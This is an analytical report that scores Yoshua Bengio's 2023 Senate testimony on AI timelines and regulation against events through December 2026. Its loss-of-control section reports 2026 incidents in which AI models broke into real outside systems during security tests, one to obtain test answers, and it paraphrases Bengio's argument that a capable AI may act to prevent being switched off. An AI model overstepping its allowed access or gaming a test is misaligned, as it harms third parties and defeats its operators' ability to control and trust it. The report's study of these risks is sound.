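# Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 Senate testimony on AI timelines and regulation, scored

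## What Bengio told the Senate and how it can be checked

On 25 July 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to the United States Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He told the senators that AI as capable as a human might be only a few years off. He asked governments to regulate AI, pay for research on its safety and set up laboratories to defend against it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The other two witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Four days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called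 these unenforceable. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he gave the purpose of the hearing as "real laws, enforceable laws".

Senators had particular reason to listen to Bengio. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He worked at a university and a research institute in Montreal, had no AI product to sell, and was warning about a technology he had helped develop. He had also changed his mind about AI only recently. In a blog post of 12 August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that when ChatGPT came out he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two was more impressed than reassured.

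### The forecast, in five wordings

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) used "human-level AI" to mean AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Superhuman AI surpasses humans on most such tasks. He gave a timeline for human-level AI five times on the day he testified, each time in different words. Two were in the written testimony, one was in a blog post, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, and two were spoken.

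| Where | When human-level AI could arrive | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | "within the next two decades, and possibly within the next few years" | about 2043 |
| Written body | "within a few years to a couple of decades" | about 2043 |
| Blog post | "within a few years or a couple of decades" | about 2043 |
| Opening statement | "within a few years or decades" | none |
| Answer to Blumenthal | "a few years, but it could also be a couple of decades" | about 2043 |

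The opening statement gives the vaguest timeline, since "decades" could mean three or eight. The body of the written testimony is the fairest version to hold him to, because it gives both a lower and an upper bound and appears next to the definition. If "a few years" means about three and "a couple of decades" means twenty, the range is roughly 2026 to 2043.

Bengio singled out a short timeline, "say within 5 years", as worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need longer than that to prepare. He treated 2028 as a date to worry about and plan for, but did not predict it.

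Later in the written testimony, Bengio made the bolder claim that there was "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away". This claim is about more capable AI arriving sooner, but he gave no number, and most people would call either 10% or 50% significant. He treated human-level and superhuman AI together because he expected the first to lead to the second. Computers can copy themselves and pool what they learn in ways that brains cannot, so he thought a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it.

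This was a sharp revision for Bengio, who wrote that he had previously thought human-level AI plausible somewhere between a few decades and a century away. In the summary he wrote "decades or even centuries". He said Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too. Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked part of what reasoning requires. Bengio added that researchers could be close to a breakthrough on that part.

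Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", a stronger claim than any of the five wordings. Bengio's reply, in the last row of the table, mentioned decades again.

Bengio's timeline estimates changed over 2023. A month before the hearing, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) allowed for either a few years or decades. In August he gave 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, the only one of these estimates with a stated probability. In December, his second submission to the Senate, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), gave "a few years to a few decades". That estimate was also for something slightly different, autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work.

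### What he asked governments to do

Bengio based his case for regulation on three ways AI could do great harm. Someone could use it as a weapon. A tool could cause unintended harm by failing or carrying a hidden bias. Or people could lose control of a system, which he thought could happen "in as little as a few years". He reasoned that an AI system with almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches the system off, so a capable system may conclude that it has to prevent that.

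Bengio argued that major harm of any of these kinds depends on four factors that governments can influence. The first is access, meaning who can use or alter a powerful system and what duties they have. He pointed out that very few people may fly a passenger jet. The second is misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. He compared setting a goal for an AI to drafting a contract, which can't cover every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. The third is raw intellectual power, which comes from algorithms, computing resources and data, all of which a state could monitor or restrict. The fourth is scope of actions, meaning what the system can affect; an AI that runs a building's heating, however clever, can do less damage than one that controls weapons.

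From there he went to three main requests:

1. Binding national and international rules, with mandatory standards, independent audits, and criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He wanted more scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries face.
2. Far more research on AI safety and governance, open to everyone.
3. Research on countermeasures, his word for ways of defending society against harmful AI systems and people who misuse AI. Several highly secure laboratories in different countries would do this work under multilateral oversight, and some of it would be secret.

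He also wanted a worldwide treaty and a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

Bengio asked in his written testimony for major investments on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technology, but at the hearing he asked for "at least as much as" the world was spending to make AI more capable. The spoken request is much easier to check, though it would also be much harder to meet. Russell told the same hearing that, by the figures he had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and that no government agency could match it.

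Bengio followed the main requests with twelve narrower measures. Four concern who may hold powerful systems and what states know about them:

- licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems
- a register of models whose training used more than a set amount of computation
- records of the size and scope of training datasets
- limits on who may obtain the source code and trained models of the most advanced systems

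Five concern how developers behave:

- ethics review boards in university and company laboratories
- safety documentation before training, before deployment and afterwards
- partly automated screening of dangerous requests
- limits on what capable systems can do in the world, for instance over the internet
- strict rules or bans on advanced AI that might develop goals of its own, with reinforcement learning (training by reward) as his example

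The other three reach well beyond AI developers:

- labels on AI-generated content
- social media and email accounts tied to a person who has shown identification face to face
- controls on biotechnology companies' sensitive data and new organisms

Some of the requests people might remember from the hearing are not in Bengio's prepared texts. He argued for a single American agency only in his closing remarks. He said the country needs one voice in talks with other governments, and that nobody could yet write into law the rules that would make sense two or three years later. Blumenthal raised the idea of mandatory incident reports and asked whether the witnesses would favour them. They nodded, and Bengio said "Absolutely," which is weak evidence that the reports were a priority for him.

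Bengio had raised the problem of open weights, the release of a trained model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it, and admitted that he did not know how to solve it. When Blumenthal asked for solutions, Bengio said an immediate one was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". Later in the hearing he asked for less: a government definition of a dangerous system and a careful evaluation before each future release. This milder proposal is closer to what he had written, which would have restricted only models above "a critical threshold of competency".

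### Which claims anyone can check

Bengio's requests can now be checked by whether governments have acted on them. A few small forecasts can also be checked. Bengio wrote that the next versions of ChatGPT would improve and make fewer mistakes, which came true, though hardly anyone doubted it. Nine days after the hearing, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a federal advisory committee, Bengio (2023) estimated that misuse of AI would directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. That period ended in August 2026, but he never specified what would count as a direct threat.

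The forecast of human-level AI could come true in any year of its range but can't be proven wrong until about 2043, which favors the forecaster. Until then, readers can ask whether the early part of the range looks more or less plausible than it did in 2023. The "significant probability" sentence is even harder to check, because Bengio would look prescient if superhuman AI arrived early but would not be proven wrong if it didn't.

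No outcome could settle some of Bengio's claims. He told Blumenthal that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He mentioned calculations but did not give them, and they are not in his written testimony. Suppose the chance were 10% without regulation and 0.1% with it. A rogue AI would be unlikely either way, and we will see only one outcome. Even a disaster under strict rules would not refute him, because he said that regulation would not bring the risk to zero. The figure shows how much he thought regulation would help, but it cannot be scored.

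Amodei made a riskier prediction in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He said that the AI of the day could supply some of the hard-to-find expertise behind a biological attack, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that AI could supply all of it within two to three years unless developers and governments put guardrails in place. He omitted that condition when he spoke. Bloomberg News put the warning in its headline, *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Amodei specified both a capability and a deadline, which passed in July 2026.

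In January 2026 Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that the company had tightened its safeguards in response. He also wrote that people had by then used AI in attacks, but not in biological ones. These figures bear on Amodei's own forecast and come from his own company. In a randomised trial from 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet, and overall success did not differ significantly between the groups. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's records and found that the AI had often given bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change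 Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had found models better at answering biology questions but still weak at completing a design task from start to finish.

Amodei was right about the direction, but "all the missing pieces" looks premature. The result is less clear because Anthropic and some of its competitors did add guardrails. Still, people can use evidence to debate his claim, which they can't do with the factor of 100.

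### How the scoring works

Bengio's forecasts are right or wrong depending on what happened. His requests need a different test, because he never said that governments would do as he asked. This report checks both on two dates: 31 December 2025, just before the forecast range begins, and 6 December 2026, about eleven months into it. Comparing the two dates also shows how much changed between them.

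Each request gets one of five adoption marks:

- In force: a binding rule covers the core of the request and already applies. For research and laboratories, governments are paying for the work at something like the scale he wanted.
- Partly in force: the rule or the money covers only some of it. An American state law can earn no more than this, since Bengio was asking for national rules.
- Voluntary only: companies or governments do it, and are free to stop.
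- Not adopted: nobody does it. Bills and speeches do not count, nor does a law whose duties have yet to start.
- Reversed: law or practice moved the other way.

This report scores the United States separately from the rest of the world because Bengio was addressing American senators, and in a combined score a European law would hide the absence of an American one.

A high score is no evidence that the testimony changed anything. Blumenthal listed licences, outside testing and labels for AI content as possible rules before any witness spoke. Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests, and Russell asked for a national agency. If Congress passed any of these measures, nobody could tell whose proposal had led to it, and the law might still be bad.

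Bengio also contributed to some of the outcomes himself. He went on to found LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and to chair an international scientific report on AI safety with a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, as he described in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Where his own work helps to fulfil a request, the mark partly reflects his persistence and is weaker evidence of whether governments took his advice.

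## The forecast of human-level AI against progress to December 2026

The range in Bengio's testimony can't be proved wrong before about 2043, and hardly even then, because he said only that human-level AI "could" arrive within it, which doesn't specify a probability. If it hasn't arrived by 2044, he can still say that its arrival was plausible.

Bengio attached a probability to only one of his estimates, and that estimate can be proved wrong. On 12 August 2023, he published that he was 90% confident human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, which means between August 2028 and August 2043.

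### What the August interval implies

Bengio didn't say how he would split the 10% outside his 90% interval of 5 to 20 years between early and late arrival, so calculating the chance of arrival by a given date requires an assumption. A reasonable one is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with 5% in each tail. The median is then √(5 × 20) = 10 years. The 5% point of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(10/5) ÷ 1.645, or 0.42. The chance of arrival within *t* years is the share of a standard bell curve below ln(*t*/10) ÷ 0.42.

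| Human-level AI arrives by | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 0.03% |
| 6 December 2026 | 0.4% |
| 31 December 2027 | 2.5% |
| August 2028 | 5% |
| August 2033 | 50% |
| August 2043 | 95% |

The small percentages depend on the lognormal shape. But whatever the shape, at most 10% of the probability can fall before August 2028, and it reaches 10% only if Bengio thought arrival after 2043 was impossible.

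Arrival in 2027 would therefore be easily consistent with the testimony, but it would also show that the interval began too late. One miss would not count heavily against him, since a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. But someone who had given even odds of arrival by the end of 2027 would have put twenty times as much probability on that outcome, and would deserve the credit.

The interval is also hard to reconcile with the "significant probability" of superhuman AI within a few years that Bengio had described to the senators. Superhuman AI is harder to achieve, so its chance of arriving within five years can't exceed the 5% for human-level AI. Stretching "a few years" to seven could reconcile the two, since the figure for human-level AI then rises to about 20%. So could reading "significant" as "large enough to act on", which 5% may well be when the stakes are catastrophic, though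 senators probably took the word to mean a higher probability.

### His own definition, made measurable

Bengio's definition of human-level AI refers to "most cognitive tasks" but does not list the tasks or specify which humans he meant. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Bengio among its 33 authors, is more exact. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult.

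Hendrycks and colleagues based their method on human intelligence testing. Psychologists have spent a century working out which mental abilities tend to go together, and the leading theory, named after Cattell, Horn and Carroll, sorts them into broad and narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, gave each ten points, and count a total of 100% as AGI. They adapted tests that people take, and a person judges whether the model can do each kind of task. A high score on an existing dataset usually isn't enough, because a developer may have trained the model on similar questions.

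| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 had full marks in two abilities and nearly full marks in a third, which isn't "most" on any reading. It scored zero for memory storage because it stops learning once training ends and starts each new session without what it picked up in the last. These scores are the best evidence that human-level AI had not arrived by the first checking date, 31 December 2025, although the newest models of that month were never scored.

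The total can mislead because adding up the abilities lets strength in one make up for the absence of another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a mind doesn't work like that. He replaced the ordinary average with a family of averages that increasingly penalize imbalance, from the arithmetic mean through the geometric to the harmonic, and then averaged across the family. On this measure, GPT-5 fell to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaced every zero with a tiny positive value, and the scores partly depend on the value he chose. His general point still stands, and Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of it when they warned that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia.

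The opposite complaint is that the test is too hard. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the testers had switched off external tools for long-term memory, so a zero there was unsurprising. A person with a poor memory can still do a job by keeping notes. This objection matters more for Bengio's testimony than for the paper, because his 2023 definition is about performing tasks, regardless of the faculties used. A score of 100% in the paper also requires mastery of every area tested, a standard many graduates would not meet. An AI could meet the testimony's definition with a much lower score.

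Hendrycks and colleagues seem not to have scored any model later than GPT-5. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In their paper they called a score of 100% unlikely within a year, and no published score contradicts that.

One co-author, Adam Khoja, gave a 50% chance in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The August interval implies about 7% and 24% for those dates. Khoja expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On one test of spatial reasoning, models' scores had risen from 43.8% to 70.8% in fifteen months, compared with 88.9% for people. Only continual learning seemed to him to need a breakthrough. He later said newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

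### What 2026 added

Other measurements cover later dates, though none covers the whole of Bengio's definition. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, times skilled people on software and research tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an update that year put the best model measured at about five working hours, with the length doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, the length would have passed thirty hours by December, but this is an extrapolation, and 31 long tasks are not many to check it with.

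The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The index rose steadily by a little over one point a month, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 that December and 162 in June 2026. It compares models with each other, so no score on it marks human level.

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the 46% covers only tasks that someone thought worth giving to an agent.

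In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

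None of these proofs would raise an AGI score. GPT-5 already had ten out of ten for mathematics, because the scale only goes up to what a well-educated adult can do.

### Has it arrived?

The argument that AI has reached human level starts from the word "most". If "humans" means ordinary adults and the tasks are desk work done with the usual tools, the leading models of December 2026 read, write, calculate and program better than nearly everyone. Denying that they are human-level because they can't remember what happened last week would require AI to be human-like, which Bengio never asked for.

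The case for no is that much human work doesn't consist of separate, checkable tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 study of AI agents' reasoning in which about half the records contained untested claims, and the agents rarely revised their conclusions when the evidence went against them. Models have also done badly at games whose rules they have to discover. Two leading models scored under 1% on such a test in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, the best score was very high for an AI but would still have been very low for a person, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. OpenAI has released a new generation of models since then, so that result may be out of date.

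On balance, human-level AI in Bengio's sense had not clearly arrived by 6 December 2026. But the dispute is now over what "most" and "humans" mean in his definition, whereas in July 2023 ChatGPT fell short however those words were read. The early part of the range in his testimony looks far more plausible than it did then.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI is from human level. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is well above Bengio's, yet the probability is 14 to 26 times what the August interval implies for his. The main evidence for the forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is limited support for so large a claim.

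Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a rival view the same day in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They too expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast anything changes. Most of that argument is about AI's effects, so it doesn't challenge Bengio's forecast of capability. But they also describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they're right, a run of proofs is poor evidence that AI will soon do as well at the rest of cognition. OpenAI's 79% and 25% show that progress can be very uneven even inside one laboratory, though the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months suggests that AI is improving at harder work too.

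### Reasoning, Turing and LeCun

Bengio's best prediction was a passing remark to the Senate that AI still lacked part of what reasoning requires and that researchers could be close to a breakthrough. Less than fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of a line of models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition and o1 solved 74%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, along with its method. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) reported that reinforcement learning alone raised an early version's score on the same competition from 15.6% to 71%.

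Bengio was less right about where the breakthrough would come from. He based his hunch on his own research, and his August post mentions more than two years' work on a new way of training networks to reason. The breakthrough instead came from a large language model plus reinforcement learning, the technique he had asked governments to restrict. Both existed in 2023, which better fits Hinton's view that the necessary pieces were probably already known.

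Bengio also wrote that AI had "essentially" reached the milestone Alan Turing proposed in 1950, when it becomes hard to tell a machine from a person in a text chat. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) tested this by having each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They picked GPT-4o, a more capable model than anything available in July 2023, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

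So Bengio was early, but he has a partial defence. Turing predicted only that machines would fool an average judge about 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2024, Jones and Bergen used an easier format, in which judges held one conversation at a time, and found that judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of chats and took real people for human in 67%.

The claim about Yann LeCun holds up worst. Bengio said in both his written testimony and the blog version that LeCun shared the timeframe of a few years to a couple of decades. In March 2024 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote on X that it would take several years if not a decade, could take much longer, and would not happen in the next year or two. His view overlaps with the far end of the range but gives little support to the near end, which made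 the testimony alarming.

### Loss of control and election misuse

Bengio warned the Senate that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". Nine days later, in his statement to the federal advisory committee, he said loss of control with existential risk could come "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". The earliest date implied by the Senate warning fell roughly in 2026.

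That summer, models from several developers entered real outside systems during security tests. The Memo, an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI's models got into another company's systems to find the answers to a test, and that OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on solving it. Anthropic disclosed four incidents and assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

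In these incidents, systems acted against their operators' intentions. Loss of control also means that operators can't reliably stop or correct a system, and the incidents don't establish that. They also didn't follow the path Bengio had stressed, in which an AI resists being switched off. They look more like the loopholes in his comparison with a contract. His warning has come partly true, in a mild form, about when he said it might.

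Bengio was more specific about democracy, where he expected direct threats from misuse between August 2024 and August 2026. At the hearing, he worried that someone could cheaply retrain a model that a company had made public to act as an internet troll or make better deepfakes (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He told TIME in late August that election meddling "could happen by the next U.S. election".

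People did try to influence elections with AI. In January 2024, before the period Bengio's forecast covered, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned voice of Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the primary. But researchers found little damage in that year's elections. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no sign that any had changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from around the world. They found that half had no deceptive purpose, and judged that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

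Such counts are a better measure of fake videos than of persuasive conversations. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. This shows what misuse might achieve, although the participants had agreed to talk. Bengio was right, and even a little late, if "direct threat" means an attempt, but the 2024 evidence is against him if it means measurable harm to an election.

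### Bengio's later estimates

Bengio has since lowered the upper end of his timeline. In May 2024, he and two dozen co-authors, including Hinton, wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI outperforming people in many critical domains might come "within this decade or the next", meaning by the end of the 2030s. In October 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked how long the world had, he called five to ten years very plausible and urged people to prepare in case it was only three.

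He was talking about dangerous machines smarter than people, a higher bar than the human-level AI in his August 2023 forecast. Even so, the far end of his new range is 2035, ten years after the October 2025 interview and eight years earlier than the far end of the old one. The near end hardly moved, since three years from October 2025 is late 2028, almost exactly where he had put it in August 2023.

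## The rules he asked for and what became law

Congress had not passed a law governing the development of the most capable AI models by either checking date. The European Union (EU) enacted several of Bengio's requests, and a few American states enacted weaker versions. Practice moved in the opposite direction from three of his requests almost everywhere.

| Request | US, 31 Dec 2025 | US, 6 Dec 2026 | Elsewhere, 31 Dec 2025 | Elsewhere, 6 Dec 2026 |
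|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Not adopted | Not adopted | Partly in force | Partly in force |
| Registration above a compute threshold | Reversed | Reversed | In force | In force |
| Safety documentation before training and deployment | Voluntary only | Partly in force | Partly in force | Partly in force |
| Independent audits | Voluntary only | Voluntary only | Voluntary only | Partly in force |
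| Incident reports | Voluntary only | Partly in force | In force | In force |
| Liability | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| A single US agency | Not adopted | Not adopted | – | – |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Partly in force | Partly in force | In force | In force |
| Limits on open weights | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
| Limits on reinforcement learning | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
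| Limits on AI acting online | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
| Identity checks for social media accounts | Not adopted | Not adopted | Partly in force | Partly in force |
| Ethics boards | Voluntary only | Voluntary only | Partly in force | Partly in force |
| Controls on biological data and organisms | Partly in force | Partly in force | Partly in force | Partly in force |

The marks for "elsewhere" are based on the strictest rule in any large jurisdiction, usually the EU and sometimes China. This is generous, particularly when the mark is based on China's rules. Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot. That works much like a licence, but the regulator is largely checking what the chatbot will say about politics. China also tied online accounts to real names years before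 Bengio testified.

Liability nearly received a higher score. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, but only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, three days after the second checking date. Bengio had mentioned liability only briefly, as one incentive for developers to take care.

### Registration by compute

Of the rules Bengio asked for, registration came closest to becoming American policy. On 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

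A developer had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how the holders guarded them, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

In September 2024 the department proposed making this routine by requiring anyone planning such a training run within six months to file quarterly notices and then answer a questionnaire. It never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The mark is "reversed" because the revocation ended a duty that had existed for almost fifteen months.

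Even while the order was in force, it gave Bengio only part of what he wanted. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, he called it an important first step on registration but pointed out that it imposed no controls, so the government would learn that a company was training a powerful model but could do nothing about it.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing it, or of learning that a model will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception that poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm, and the Commission decides. The developer must also keep technical documentation of the model's design, training data, computation, energy use and testing for the Commission's AI Office. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August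 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The factor of ten matters in practice. A standard estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

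DeepSeek's R1 would have escaped both. DeepSeek built it on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The later training in reasoning added comparatively little. So one of the most important models of 2025 used about a third of the computation that triggers the European duty. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, and Bengio had said in December 2023 that any threshold would have to change as AI became more efficient. But a register that relies on officials to notice capable models below the threshold is much weaker than the one he described to the senators.

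### Congress and the White House

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework that came closer to Bengio's list than anything else in Washington. It proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have to test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit the company. The framework would also have let people sue AI companies for harm.

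Three years later, the two senators were still asking for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

For much of this period, the more active debate was over whether Congress would stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have set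 uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

By December the mood had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
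| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Bengio's written testimony most resembles a combination of the last two. Bills that have not passed receive no credit here, and even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

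The administration had meanwhile taken some steps towards oversight, all of them voluntary for companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

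Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. The current practice may feel like licensing to a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House. But under a licensing system, a company can be punished for not having a licence, and no federal law provides for that, so the mark for licences stays at "not adopted".

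The United States also has no single AI agency. The closest is a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models but does not regulate them. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. Bengio wanted one American voice on AI, but presumably one with its own expertise and legal powers.

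### What the states did instead

California nearly enacted a law much closer to his testimony. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which Bengio publicly supported. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

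Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His argument gained some support within four months, when R1 was released. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept the same computing threshold.

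SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer that is above the threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a safety report when it releases a new model, and send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

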